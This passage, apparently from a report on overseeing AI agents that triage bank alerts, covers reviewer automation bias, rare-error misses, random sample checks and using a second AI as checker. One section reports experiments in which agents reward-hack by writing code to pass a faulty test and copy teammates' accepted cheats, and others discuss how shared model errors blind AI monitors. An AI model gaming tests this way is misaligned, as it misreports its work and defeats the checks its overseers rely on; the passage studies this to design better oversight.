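An agent that passes every launch test will still make mistakes, and most firms rely on the person who approves its decisions to catch them. *READY or Not* assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Real reviewers sometimes do well and sometimes barely check the decisions. How well they do depends a lot on what they can see besides the machine's answer, how often that answer is wrong, and how much time they have.

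### Automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst approves closing the case on the ten $3,000 deposits because the agent called them restaurant takings. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker raises a debt although the payslips in the file disprove it.

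Research indicates that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on the machine, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them rely on it less. Training is only a partial remedy, because *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that the bias toward relying on the machine persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

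People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful tool because they have seen it fail. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied aversion in predictions about the future, such as next year's sales, and automation bias in diagnosis, where the answer already exists. Triage is closer to diagnosis, since an invoice is already either forged or genuine. Too much trust is therefore probably the greater danger, at least until staff have seen the agent make a few bad mistakes.

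Reviewers also trust advice more when it matches what they already believe. *'Just like I thought'* tested a mock predictive-policing system on Dutch police officers, who followed its recommendations when they matched the officers' professional intuition. In other experiments, people assessed teachers using a prediction that contradicted the other evidence. They deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert, but they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers are thus least likely to correct an agent's error when they share the mistaken belief behind it.

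### When the rationale replaces the evidence

A scoring model gives the reviewer a number, while an agent built on a language model gives her a paragraph of reasons. These reasons may not make checking easier. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one where the explanations had nothing to do with how the system worked. The Dutch officers' trust didn't change when they received explanations.

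Those experiments used simpler systems than today's agents, which write longer and more fluent explanations. At the rate Torres and colleagues measured for their best system, a ten-sentence rationale would contain about one sentence that its cited sources don't support. The reviewer has to open the sources to find it, which is work the bank bought the agent to save.

Hu, Yao and Lu (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law and health care about their use of language models. Many treated all output as an unverified draft. One analyst said this didn't make the work more efficient: "it's just adding to my 'auditing' workload." Interviews can't measure how many errors such people catch, but they do show that reviewers must choose between checking everything, which takes up most of the time saved, and trusting the text to keep that time.

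### Rare errors are easy to overlook

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this four-fold increase.

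The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how they inspect less of the image before answering "no", which makes them faster and less accurate. They may also get into the habit of pressing the same button, which could easily happen to anyone who approves closures all day.

Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

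At the hypothetical bank, the agent wrongly closes 100 of 80,000 alerts, or 0.125%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives a similar figure, 0.115%, for the incidence of breast cancer in Australia. If ten analysts approved all the closures, each would come across a wrong one about every five weeks, and she would not find out if she missed it.

Of the 20,000 alerts that the agent escalates, 1,900, or 9.5%, deserve a report, compared with 2% in the original queue. The higher rate should help reviewers catch them, but it doesn't eliminate the problem of missed alerts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

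Searching a picture differs from reading a bank file, so nobody should apply these percentages to compliance work. But the reason for stopping early is the same in both. An analyst who has read 300 harmless files has learned to expect the next one to be harmless.

### The call screeners who overrode a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from a fault in a tool used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model put a child's risk of being removed from home in its top range, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

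Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed workers scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later used a dataset of 11,802 reports to calculate the correct scores and compare them with the workers' decisions.

The workers used the tool: they still investigated about 45% of reports after it was introduced, but their choices moved closer to the model's estimates. They also noticed many of its mistakes. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. For cases that the tool should have marked as mandatory, they investigated roughly the same share however low the displayed score was.

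These overrides seem to have been good decisions. Investigators who visited families in that 11-to-15 range opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. Some of the families marked by mistake may have needed an investigation anyway, since the corrected score is better but still an estimate.

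De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. The workers had heard the call, which the model had not used, and could look up the original records in another system. They had learned to do the job before the tool existed. They also saw only a score, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from looking at the records. The study looked back at real decisions, so it can't show which reason mattered most.

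It also helped that reports deserving attention were common, so workers had no reason to expect every case to be harmless. A bank analyst who approves an agent's closures works under nearly opposite conditions. She reads the agent's account of evidence it collected itself, and the agent is wrong in about one case in 800.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills after treatment. It compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test or procedure necessary. Cigna pays if they match, and otherwise one of its doctors signs the refusal.

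In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 refusals took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

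Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all claims. According to Cigna, the check doesn't deny anybody care because it takes place after treatment, and a doctor who entered the wrong code can resubmit the bill. Cigna described the system as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI, and said its medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match.

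Most of the reply is consistent with the documents. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims checked, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. But the reply has no explanation of how a doctor can review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Spending five minutes on each refused claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is roughly 75 doctors working full time over the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that individual review would be an "administrative hassle".

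Cigna could reasonably limit careful medical review of a fixed list to when doctors write it, but it would then have to tell patients that a rule had refused their claim. A doctor's signature suggests that someone considered the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a refusal letter signed by a Cigna doctor for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he only learned he had one from the test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and a Cigna document estimated that 5% would appeal.

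Patients have since sued Cigna. According to Courthouse News, the judge let part of the case go ahead because Cigna itself requires a doctor to assess the need for care. In that ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs had not had their claims refused through PxDx. Cigna's evidence was that PxDx refusals come with a particular letter, which those three never received. The two sides were still taking witness testimony in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

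### How many analysts the queue needs

A bank can work out in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time for each alert. The hypothetical bank's agent escalates 20,000 alerts a year, which take 10,000 hours to review at 30 minutes each. An analyst might have 1,650 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings, so the bank needs about six analysts. If it employs three, they can spend only about 15 minutes on each alert.

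Employing three analysts instead of six saves 5,000 hours, or $500,000 at $100 an hour. If each miss costs $20,000, 25 more misses would cancel that saving. The queue contains 1,900 deserving cases, so the cut loses money if the share that analysts catch falls by more than 1.3 percentage points. A fall from 70% to 60% would add 190 misses and cost $3.8 million.

A vendor may argue that 15 minutes are enough because the agent has already collected the evidence. This may be true, but the bank should test it before cutting staff by giving analysts similar files with known answers under both time limits.

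Six analysts also have no spare time. If the number of alerts rises by 10%, either 2,000 go unread by the end of the year or the time for each falls to 27 minutes. Under the more cautious allocation described earlier, people read 30,700 alerts, which takes 15,350 hours and nine or ten analysts.

The same arithmetic applies to having a person approve every closure. A supervisor who spends 90 seconds on each of the 80,000 closures uses 2,000 hours a year. In that time, analysts could do 4,000 half-hour reviews of the riskier payment alerts, which would contain about 32 deserving cases. If they caught 70%, they would find about 22. To do as well, the supervisor would have to catch 22 of the 100 wrong closures, with 90 seconds per file and only one wrong closure in every 800 files.

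### Why an override rate proves little

Firms often cite the share of recommendations that reviewers reject as evidence that review works. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides at random | 5% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95 |
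| Overrides with skill | 5% | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Two of these reviewers have the same override rate, but one nearly doubles the number of errors while the other removes more than half of them. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may make few errors.

Green describes American judges who regularly overrode a risk tool's advice to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. The judges were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Measured by override rate alone, this would count as vigorous oversight. Some European guidance treats a process as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. A firm that responded by setting its staff a quota of overrides would encourage them to overturn correct decisions.

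The bank needs two other numbers: the shares of wrong and correct recommendations that reviewers reject. Evans and colleagues' experiment is a good model for measuring them. The bank could spread 100 files with deliberately wrong recommendations over a year's work, few enough that errors remain rare, and prevent any real consequences. If analysts catch 70, their true catch rate on such files is probably between 60 and 79%. To measure how often analysts reject correct recommendations, the bank could use ordinary files from the same queue that senior staff have already investigated.

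### Designing the review

One remedy is to have the reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Green, who doubts most remedies, lists this among the promising ones because experiments have found it can improve joint decisions. It is slow, since the reviewer has to study every file as if there were no agent. It may also make people cling to their first answer, given that the Dutch officers favoured advice that matched their own view. A firm could require it for all actions against people, where mistakes are serious, and for a random share of other cases. The provisional decisions would also give the firm human verdicts that the agent has not influenced.

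An arrangement that takes less effort is to show reviewers the transactions and documents first and the agent's reasoning afterwards. The support for this is indirect and comes from the Allegheny workers, who had the original records but no explanation, and from the experiments in which explanations increased trust in wrong answers. The screen should at least link every claim in the agent's reasoning to the passage it relies on, so that reviewers can check a claim in seconds.

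Planting cases with known answers works well for measuring reviewers' performance, but it is less reliable for keeping them alert. People are more likely to miss targets that are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much of the research on remedies has been disappointing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not raise detection above what two screeners achieve. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. Between the ordinary images, they showed people short bursts of images in which targets were common and gave immediate feedback. This also produced more false alarms.

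More false alarms are a serious drawback in cancer screening, but they may be acceptable at a bank. At the costs given earlier, one additional catch saves enough to cover 400 unnecessary reviews. An analyst could start each day with ten practice files, half of them containing an error, and see the answers right away. This exercise is untested in compliance work, so the bank should compare the catch rates of analysts who do it with those of analysts who don't.

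Many review screens let a person agree with one click but require a written reason and a supervisor's approval to disagree. The Allegheny workers dropped about a third of the mandatory cases despite these requirements, which probably stopped some others who had doubts. A bank can make agreeing and disagreeing equally laborious by asking for one sentence of evidence either way. It should also avoid judging reviewers mainly by speed, as managers may be tempted to do with a scorecard like Cigna's.

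Automating part of a job can weaken the skills people need for the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined the hotline after the tool arrived would be as good at spotting its mistakes as those who had worked without it. To maintain those skills, a bank could have each analyst spend one day in ten on raw alerts, with the agent's output hidden. No trial has shown how much of this rotation is enough, but it would also help keep staff able to do the work if the bank ever suspends the agent.

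### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made solely by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token human approval. Others require that a person be free to override the machine, and seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. People are poor at telling which recommendations are wrong, and agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff who must then check it.

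Requiring human oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because the public may accept a faulty system it would otherwise reject if a person signs off on the output. Green's example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. He points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

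The requirement also shifts blame to the people who use the software. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the people who had handled the investigation. The detective had done poor work but hadn't chosen the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

The same could easily happen at a bank. If managers employ three analysts when six are needed, and one analyst approves a forged invoice after 15 minutes, the log contains her name but not the managers' names. The log should therefore also record the queue length, the time available for each case, and the name of whoever set them.

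The best reply to Green's conclusion that people can't reliably perform oversight starts with the Allegheny County study, which he mentions but gives little weight against the laboratory experiments and the record of judges. The call workers in that study were trained staff making real decisions, and they caught many errors because they had information the model lacked. Reviewers in triage can often get such information too. An analyst can phone the branch, a caseworker can ask for payslips, and a nurse can call the doctor. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about what a person will do, where the reviewer has no such fact to check.

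This reply holds only where reviewers have that information and the time to use it. It does not apply to a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds or a supervisor who approves 320 closures a day. It also does not answer Green's point about blame, which would hold even if reviewers were excellent.

Green doesn't want algorithms to make these decisions alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. A bank can't put its monitoring rules to a public vote, because launderers would read them. It can still adopt the second requirement and refuse to count human approval as a safeguard until it has measured how many of the AI agent's wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. If they catch 30%, the bank should treat the other 70% as decisions the agent makes alone.

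## Finding errors among the cases the AI closed

When an AI agent closes alerts alone, nobody sees most of its decisions, so reviewers can't correct the errors among them. To find out how many there are, a bank has to reopen some of the closed alerts. The simplest way is a sample check, a careful second review of a random selection. Wrongly closed alerts are rare, however, so a small sample will usually contain none.

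### How many closed alerts to check

At the hypothetical bank, the agent closes 80,000 alerts, 100 of them wrongly, or one in 800. If checkers reopen 1,000 of the closed alerts at random, the chance that the sample contains no errors is (1 − 1/800)^1,000, or 29%. They need to reopen about 2,400 for a 95% chance of including at least one error.

When n checks find no misses, the bank can again use the upper bound of 3 ÷ n from the pre-launch tests, which statisticians call the "rule of three". The three comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the miss rate p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Under the cautious allocation described earlier, analysts check 700 of the agent's 70,000 closures each year. If they find no misses in a year, the bank can conclude only that the miss rate is below 0.43%, and that bound is still above its limit of 0.25%. A second year without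 misses would lower the bound to 0.21%, but the bank can combine the two years only if it hasn't changed the agent in between.

Detecting a change in the miss rate is harder still. A sample of 500 checks a quarter contains 0.6 misses on average, and only 1.9 if the agent starts missing three times as many cases. A bank that investigates whenever it finds two or more misses would do so needlessly in 13% of normal quarters and would fail to investigate in 44% of quarters when the miss rate had tripled.

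Adding up the last four quarters gives a clearer signal. The bank would expect to find 2.5 misses in a normal year and 7.5 in a bad one. If it investigates when the total reaches six, it raises a false alarm in 4% of normal years and detects the tripling in 76% of bad ones. But by then a year has passed, and the 200 extra misses have cost $4 million.

### When the checkers miss cases too

These figures assume that checkers recognise every miss they reopen. If they recognise 70%, the bank needs about 3,400 checks instead of 2,400 for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. The rule of three becomes 3 ÷ (0.7 × n), so showing that the miss rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,700 checks with no misses found, instead of 1,200.

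The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has worked on the same problem for years. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS estimated from these audits that individuals failed to declare $145 billion a year in tax in 2014 to 2016. Correcting for what examiners had probably missed raised the estimate to $278 billion. If the correction is right, careful audits found only slightly more than half of the undeclared tax.

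The IRS made the correction by comparing examiners who had audited similar returns and estimating what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. This estimate is too low if every examiner misses the same violations, and too high if the "best" examiners report violations that don't exist. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with income above $30 million and generally identified different issues from the regular examiners, a gap that comparing regular examiners with each other can't reveal.

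The officials in charge of those examiners were unfamiliar with the correction, so they couldn't use it to improve training. In July 2025 the IRS told GAO that it was developing a new method for the estimate due in summer 2026. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reports that the IRS has delayed that estimate.

A bank can measure its checkers more directly by having two of them read the same files without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose one finds 12 deserving cases in a batch, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first checker found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. The second found 8 of the first's 12, or 67%. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15 cases, of which the two together found 14. These estimates are also too optimistic if the checkers tend to miss the same cases. The batch should contain plenty of deserving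 cases, since ordinary closures would yield too few to compare.

### Checking more where the risk is higher

A bank can find more misses with the same number of checks by concentrating them where misses are more likely. In the earlier example, 70,000 of the closed cases contain 20 misses, and the other 10,000, from a newer payment product, contain 80. The table compares three ways to divide 2,000 checks between these groups. The last column gives the standard deviation of the bank's estimate of total misses, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the true figure of 100.

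| Checks in the larger group | Checks in the newer product | Misses in the sample, on average | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | 250 | 2.5 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.3 | 47 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 15.2 | 120 |

To estimate the total number of misses, the bank weights each miss it finds by the number of closures it represents. With 1,000 checks in each group, a miss in the larger group counts as 70 and one in the newer product counts as 10. Without the weights, the bank would overestimate its miss rate more than threefold.

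Concentrating nearly all the checks on the riskier group finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate of how many there are, because a single miss found in the larger group would then count as 700. Each group therefore needs a minimum number of checks, even if the bank believes it is safe.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested this idea on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Because those audits covered a random sample of taxpayers, the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year and know what each would have found. They delayed every result by a year, as happens with real audits.

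Auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million over the period, while auditing returns purely at random recovered $12.7 million. But a model trained on the targeted audits gave estimates of underpayment among all taxpayers that were off by 16.4% on average.

One audit-selection method sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment, picks riskier groups more often, chooses at random within each group, and weights the results to account for each return's probability of selection. It recovered $41.5 million, and its estimates showed almost no systematic error. It gave up so little revenue that the difference could be due to chance. But individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from purely random audits, so an agency that wants a precise figure every year needs more random checks than this method provides.

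Targeting also reduced the burden on honest people. Tax didn't change meaningfully for 53% of the people audited under random selection, compared with 38% under the mixed method. At a benefits agency, a check may mean another demand for payslips. The agency can limit this burden by checking a closed flag against official records first and writing to the claimant only if it finds a discrepancy.

The IRS has since moved in this direction. According to GAO, the IRS cut its yearly research sample from about 14,000 returns to 4,000 and now uses AI models to help select them. It draws 1,500 from the whole population, so that every return has some chance of selection, and chooses the other 2,500 because underpayment is likely. The smaller sample gives less detail: the old one included more than 2,500 claims for a tax credit for low-income workers each year, and the new one includes fewer than 500.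 If a bank shrinks its sample, its error estimates for individual alert types will likewise become unreliable before its estimate of the overall rate does.

### Full investigations, the alert threshold and planted cases

A checker who spends half an hour on a closed alert mostly sees the same evidence the agent had, so a forged invoice that looks genuine may mislead her too. Some closed alerts should therefore get a full investigation, in which somebody phones the branch or asks the customer for the contract behind a payment.

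*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers randomly select which claims to investigate, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud. If one claim has an estimated probability of 30% and another of 10%, and the insurer can investigate only one, the first would have a 75% chance of being selected. Because the second could still be selected, the insurer can discover that its estimate was wrong.

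None of these checks covers activity that never raised an alert. The bank can look for missed cases by reviewing activity just below its alert thresholds. Suppose a rule flags customers who deposit more than $20,000 in cash within fifteen days, and analysts review 200 customers who deposited between $15,000 and $20,000. If four deserve a report, the rate is 2%, the same as among the bank's alerts, so the threshold is probably too high. If none do, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and the bank would need to review 1,200 customers and find none who deserve a report to show that the rate is below 0.25%.

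Reviewing cases near the threshold works only if the rule measures the right thing. TD's rules for Zelle payments were so badly designed that most suspicious accounts would not have come close to triggering them. The bank should also pick some accounts at random and read a few months of their statements, as government examiners do.

The bank can keep using the planted cases from before launch, because they reveal a decline quickly. The agent closes 100 of the bank's 2,000 deserving cases, or 5%. If the bank plants 100 realistic cases a quarter, the agent should miss about five, or about 15 if its miss rate triples. An alarm that goes off at ten or more misses would be false in about 3% of normal quarters and would detect the tripling in about 94% of bad ones. The same change was barely visible in 500 random checks, because almost all of them were of innocent customers. The bank still needs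 random checks, because planted cases cover only known patterns.

### What customs inspections show about random checks

Checking closed cases at random takes time away from suspicious ones. Customs offices face the same tradeoff when they decide which shipments to open, and several African countries used to inspect nearly all their imports. Those countries' records show which shipments were fraudulent, including ones a more selective system would have let through.

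*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used records from three of these countries, labelled M, N and T, to simulate several years in which officers opened only 10% of shipments. A model chose the shipments and learned each week from what the officers found. One version picked only the most suspicious shipments, while another picked 90% that way and the rest at random. The table shows how much of the extra duty available at that inspection rate each version was collecting by the end.

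| Country | All checks targeted | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Two countries had supplied most of one type of goods to country T, but a third took over from 2017. The purely targeted model kept sending officers to familiar kinds of shipment and learned little about the new ones. The random checks brought in only about 1% of the revenue, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the model learned from them. More sophisticated ways of choosing the exploratory 10% raised the result in country T only to about 58%, so simple random selection provided most of the benefit.

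*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, used a different model and added a fourth country, C. The best share of random checks was 10% in country T and 20% in country C, but zero in countries M and N, which suggests that the small gains the earlier study found in those two countries may not be reliable. In country C, purely targeted checks worked best until 2018, when trade patterns shifted. Random checks thus make detection slightly worse while trade patterns are stable, but improve it when they change.

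The benefit of random checks was clearest for importers the model had never seen. In country T, purely targeted checks secured 1.1% of the extra duty available from new importers, while a system that adjusted its share of random checks as trade changed secured 13.2%. A bank's model similarly has little data on the bank's newest customers and products.

A bank would probably learn more slowly than these customs offices did. In country T, about 8% of shipments were fraudulent, so 1,000 random inspections would find about 80 frauds, whereas 1,000 of the bank's closures contain about one miss. Opening a container also gives a more definite answer than a bank's investigation does. The customs results are a good reason never to stop checking at random, but they don't justify giving 10 or 20% of a bank's investigation time to closed alerts.

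### A second AI as checker

People can check only a few thousand closures a year, but a second AI could read all 80,000. Suppose it flags 60 of the 100 misses and wrongly flags 1% of the correct closures. Analysts would have about 860 alerts to review, which would cost $43,000. Even if the second AI flagged only 20 misses and analysts recognised 14 of them, the bank would spend about $41,000 on reviews, plus the cost of running the AI, and avoid $280,000 in losses.

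The second AI may share the agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

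Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another vendor therefore helps less than it seems to, especially if the bank chooses each vendor's most accurate model.

Shared errors also distort measurements. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Suppose the bank's agent has begun to miss 300 cases a year, which is above the limit, and the second AI finds 60 of them. If the bank assumes that the second AI catches 60% of misses, it will estimate that the agent missed only 100 cases and conclude that it is within the limit. The second AI actually caught only 20%, because it made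 the same mistakes as the agent on the other 240.

The bank can use a second AI to find misses, but it needs people to measure how many remain. They must randomly check some closures that both systems considered correct, since that is where shared errors are. The bank can also make the second AI less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes by giving it the original documents instead of the agent's summary, hiding the agent's verdict, and asking it for the strongest argument for filing a report. Ordinary software can add a different kind of check, such as comparing dates or searching for the same invoice number in several customers' files.

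### When agents copy each other's shortcuts

Agents that can read each other's work may share mistakes they would not have made alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that a correct solution would fail. The agents had instructions to report faulty tests and not to write code just to pass them.

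Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

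Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, only 20% of agents cheated if no one had accepted the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

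The reviewer caught almost everything, even though it was the same model as the agents it checked. This is consistent with the research on shared errors. A well-forged invoice may deceive every model that reads it, but any reviewer who looks for code written to satisfy one particular test can see it. A second AI is therefore likely to be better at catching forbidden shortcuts, such as closing an alert without opening a required source, than at catching misjudged evidence.

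All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages don't predict what would happen at a bank. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A bank should test the model it uses on cases where the shared record already contains a shortcut.

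The risk is greatest where agents can look up how other agents closed similar alerts. If an agent skips checking a slow company register and its closure is accepted, it leaves an example for the others. The bank can restrict the examples to cases that a person has investigated, and remove rejected closures instead of just labelling them, though Vaid has not tested whether removal works. Starting each alert in a new conversation should also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, close to the 32% among agents with no such history.

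### Early warning signs

Sample checks take months to reveal a change, so the bank should also watch figures it can calculate every day. The bank can use these figures to decide where to check, although none of them shows that a closure was wrong.

**Closure rate.** The agent normally closes 80% of alerts, or about 1,600 of the 2,000 that arrive each week. Chance alone usually moves that number by no more than 36, so 60 extra closures in a week would be worth investigating. But if the agent's misses tripled, it would close only about four more alerts a week, too few to notice in the total. The change may be visible if all four belong to one alert type. If the agent usually closes ten of 20 alerts of that type each week and now closes 14, after four weeks it will have closed 56 instead of 40, which is very unlikely to be chance. The bank should therefore track the closure rate for each alert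 type, but expect some false signals if it tracks many types.

**Case mix.** The agent may be handling customers, countries or documents that were rare when the bank tested it. Mai and colleagues measured such shifts with a score from 0 to 1 that compares incoming shipments with those of the previous four weeks. In country C, the score jumped from about 0.05 to 0.2 in 2018, around the time purely targeted checks began to fall behind. Purely targeted checks tended to do worse when the score was higher, but the link was moderate in country T and weak in country C. A rising score is therefore a reason to do more random checks, but it doesn't prove that the agent is failing.

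A shift can also be hard to detect when it affects only a small group of cases. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) simulated changes that affected only 1% of the possible cases. In one test, its method needed an average of about 18 rounds of sampling to detect a large change and about 120 rounds to detect a change one-third as large.

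If the agent records its reason for each closure in a fixed field, the bank can count how often each reason appears. A sudden rise in closures explained as "family support" may mean that customers have changed, that a software update has changed the agent, or that somebody has learned the agent closes cases when given this explanation. Analysts can read 30 of those files in two days and probably tell which of these happened. The bank should also look for closures that rest on near-identical documents from supposedly unrelated customers.

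### Opponents who learn what gets closed

Unlike ordinary customers, criminals change their behaviour in response to the bank's software. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters sometimes repeat old tricks to see whether the system still catches them. It adds that their gradual adjustments are hard to tell apart from the sudden shifts that a company causes by changing its own platform. A bank can distinguish the two more easily if it keeps a dated list of its new products, rule changes and software updates, and checks each unexplained shift against it.

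One response is to learn quickly from recent cases. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system, used by an online retailer, that combines several fraud indicators and gives older evidence steadily less weight so that it can adapt as fraudsters change tactics. But such a system may also become worse at detecting old tactics, and criminals will find this out when they try them again. The bank should therefore keep its past cases in the set it plants each quarter.

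Random checks are especially useful against criminals, who can learn what the agent closes but not which closures a person will reopen. The more often a criminal repeats a trick, the more likely a checker is to see it. If the bank randomly checks 1% of closures and its checkers catch 70% of the misses they review, each repetition has a 0.7% chance of being caught. The chance that a checker has caught the trick is about 50% after 100 repetitions and 88% after 300.

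Checking more cases also helps to find faults in the agent itself. In the bad year described earlier, the agent misread a common type of alert and missed 1,000 extra cases. Checking 1% of closed cases would uncover the first of these after about 143 misses on average, or a little over seven weeks. Checking 3% would uncover it after about 48 misses, or two and a half weeks. At $20,000 per miss, the 95 avoided misses are worth $1.9 million in a bad year, or an average of $95,000 a year if such a year comes once in 20. The extra 1,600 checks cost $80,000, so the higher rate barely pays for itself. It clearly does if each miss in a bad year costs $60,000, as assumed earlier.

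The calculation depends on the checker treating a wrongly closed alert as a possible sign of others. If she only reopens that alert, the bank learns almost nothing. She should also search the closed alerts for others with the same document, reason or counterparty, and have somebody read them.

### What a year of checking costs

The table shows a possible yearly plan for the hypothetical bank if its agent closes 80,000 alerts. The plan assumes that each review takes half an hour, each planted case takes an hour to prepare and each full investigation takes five hours.

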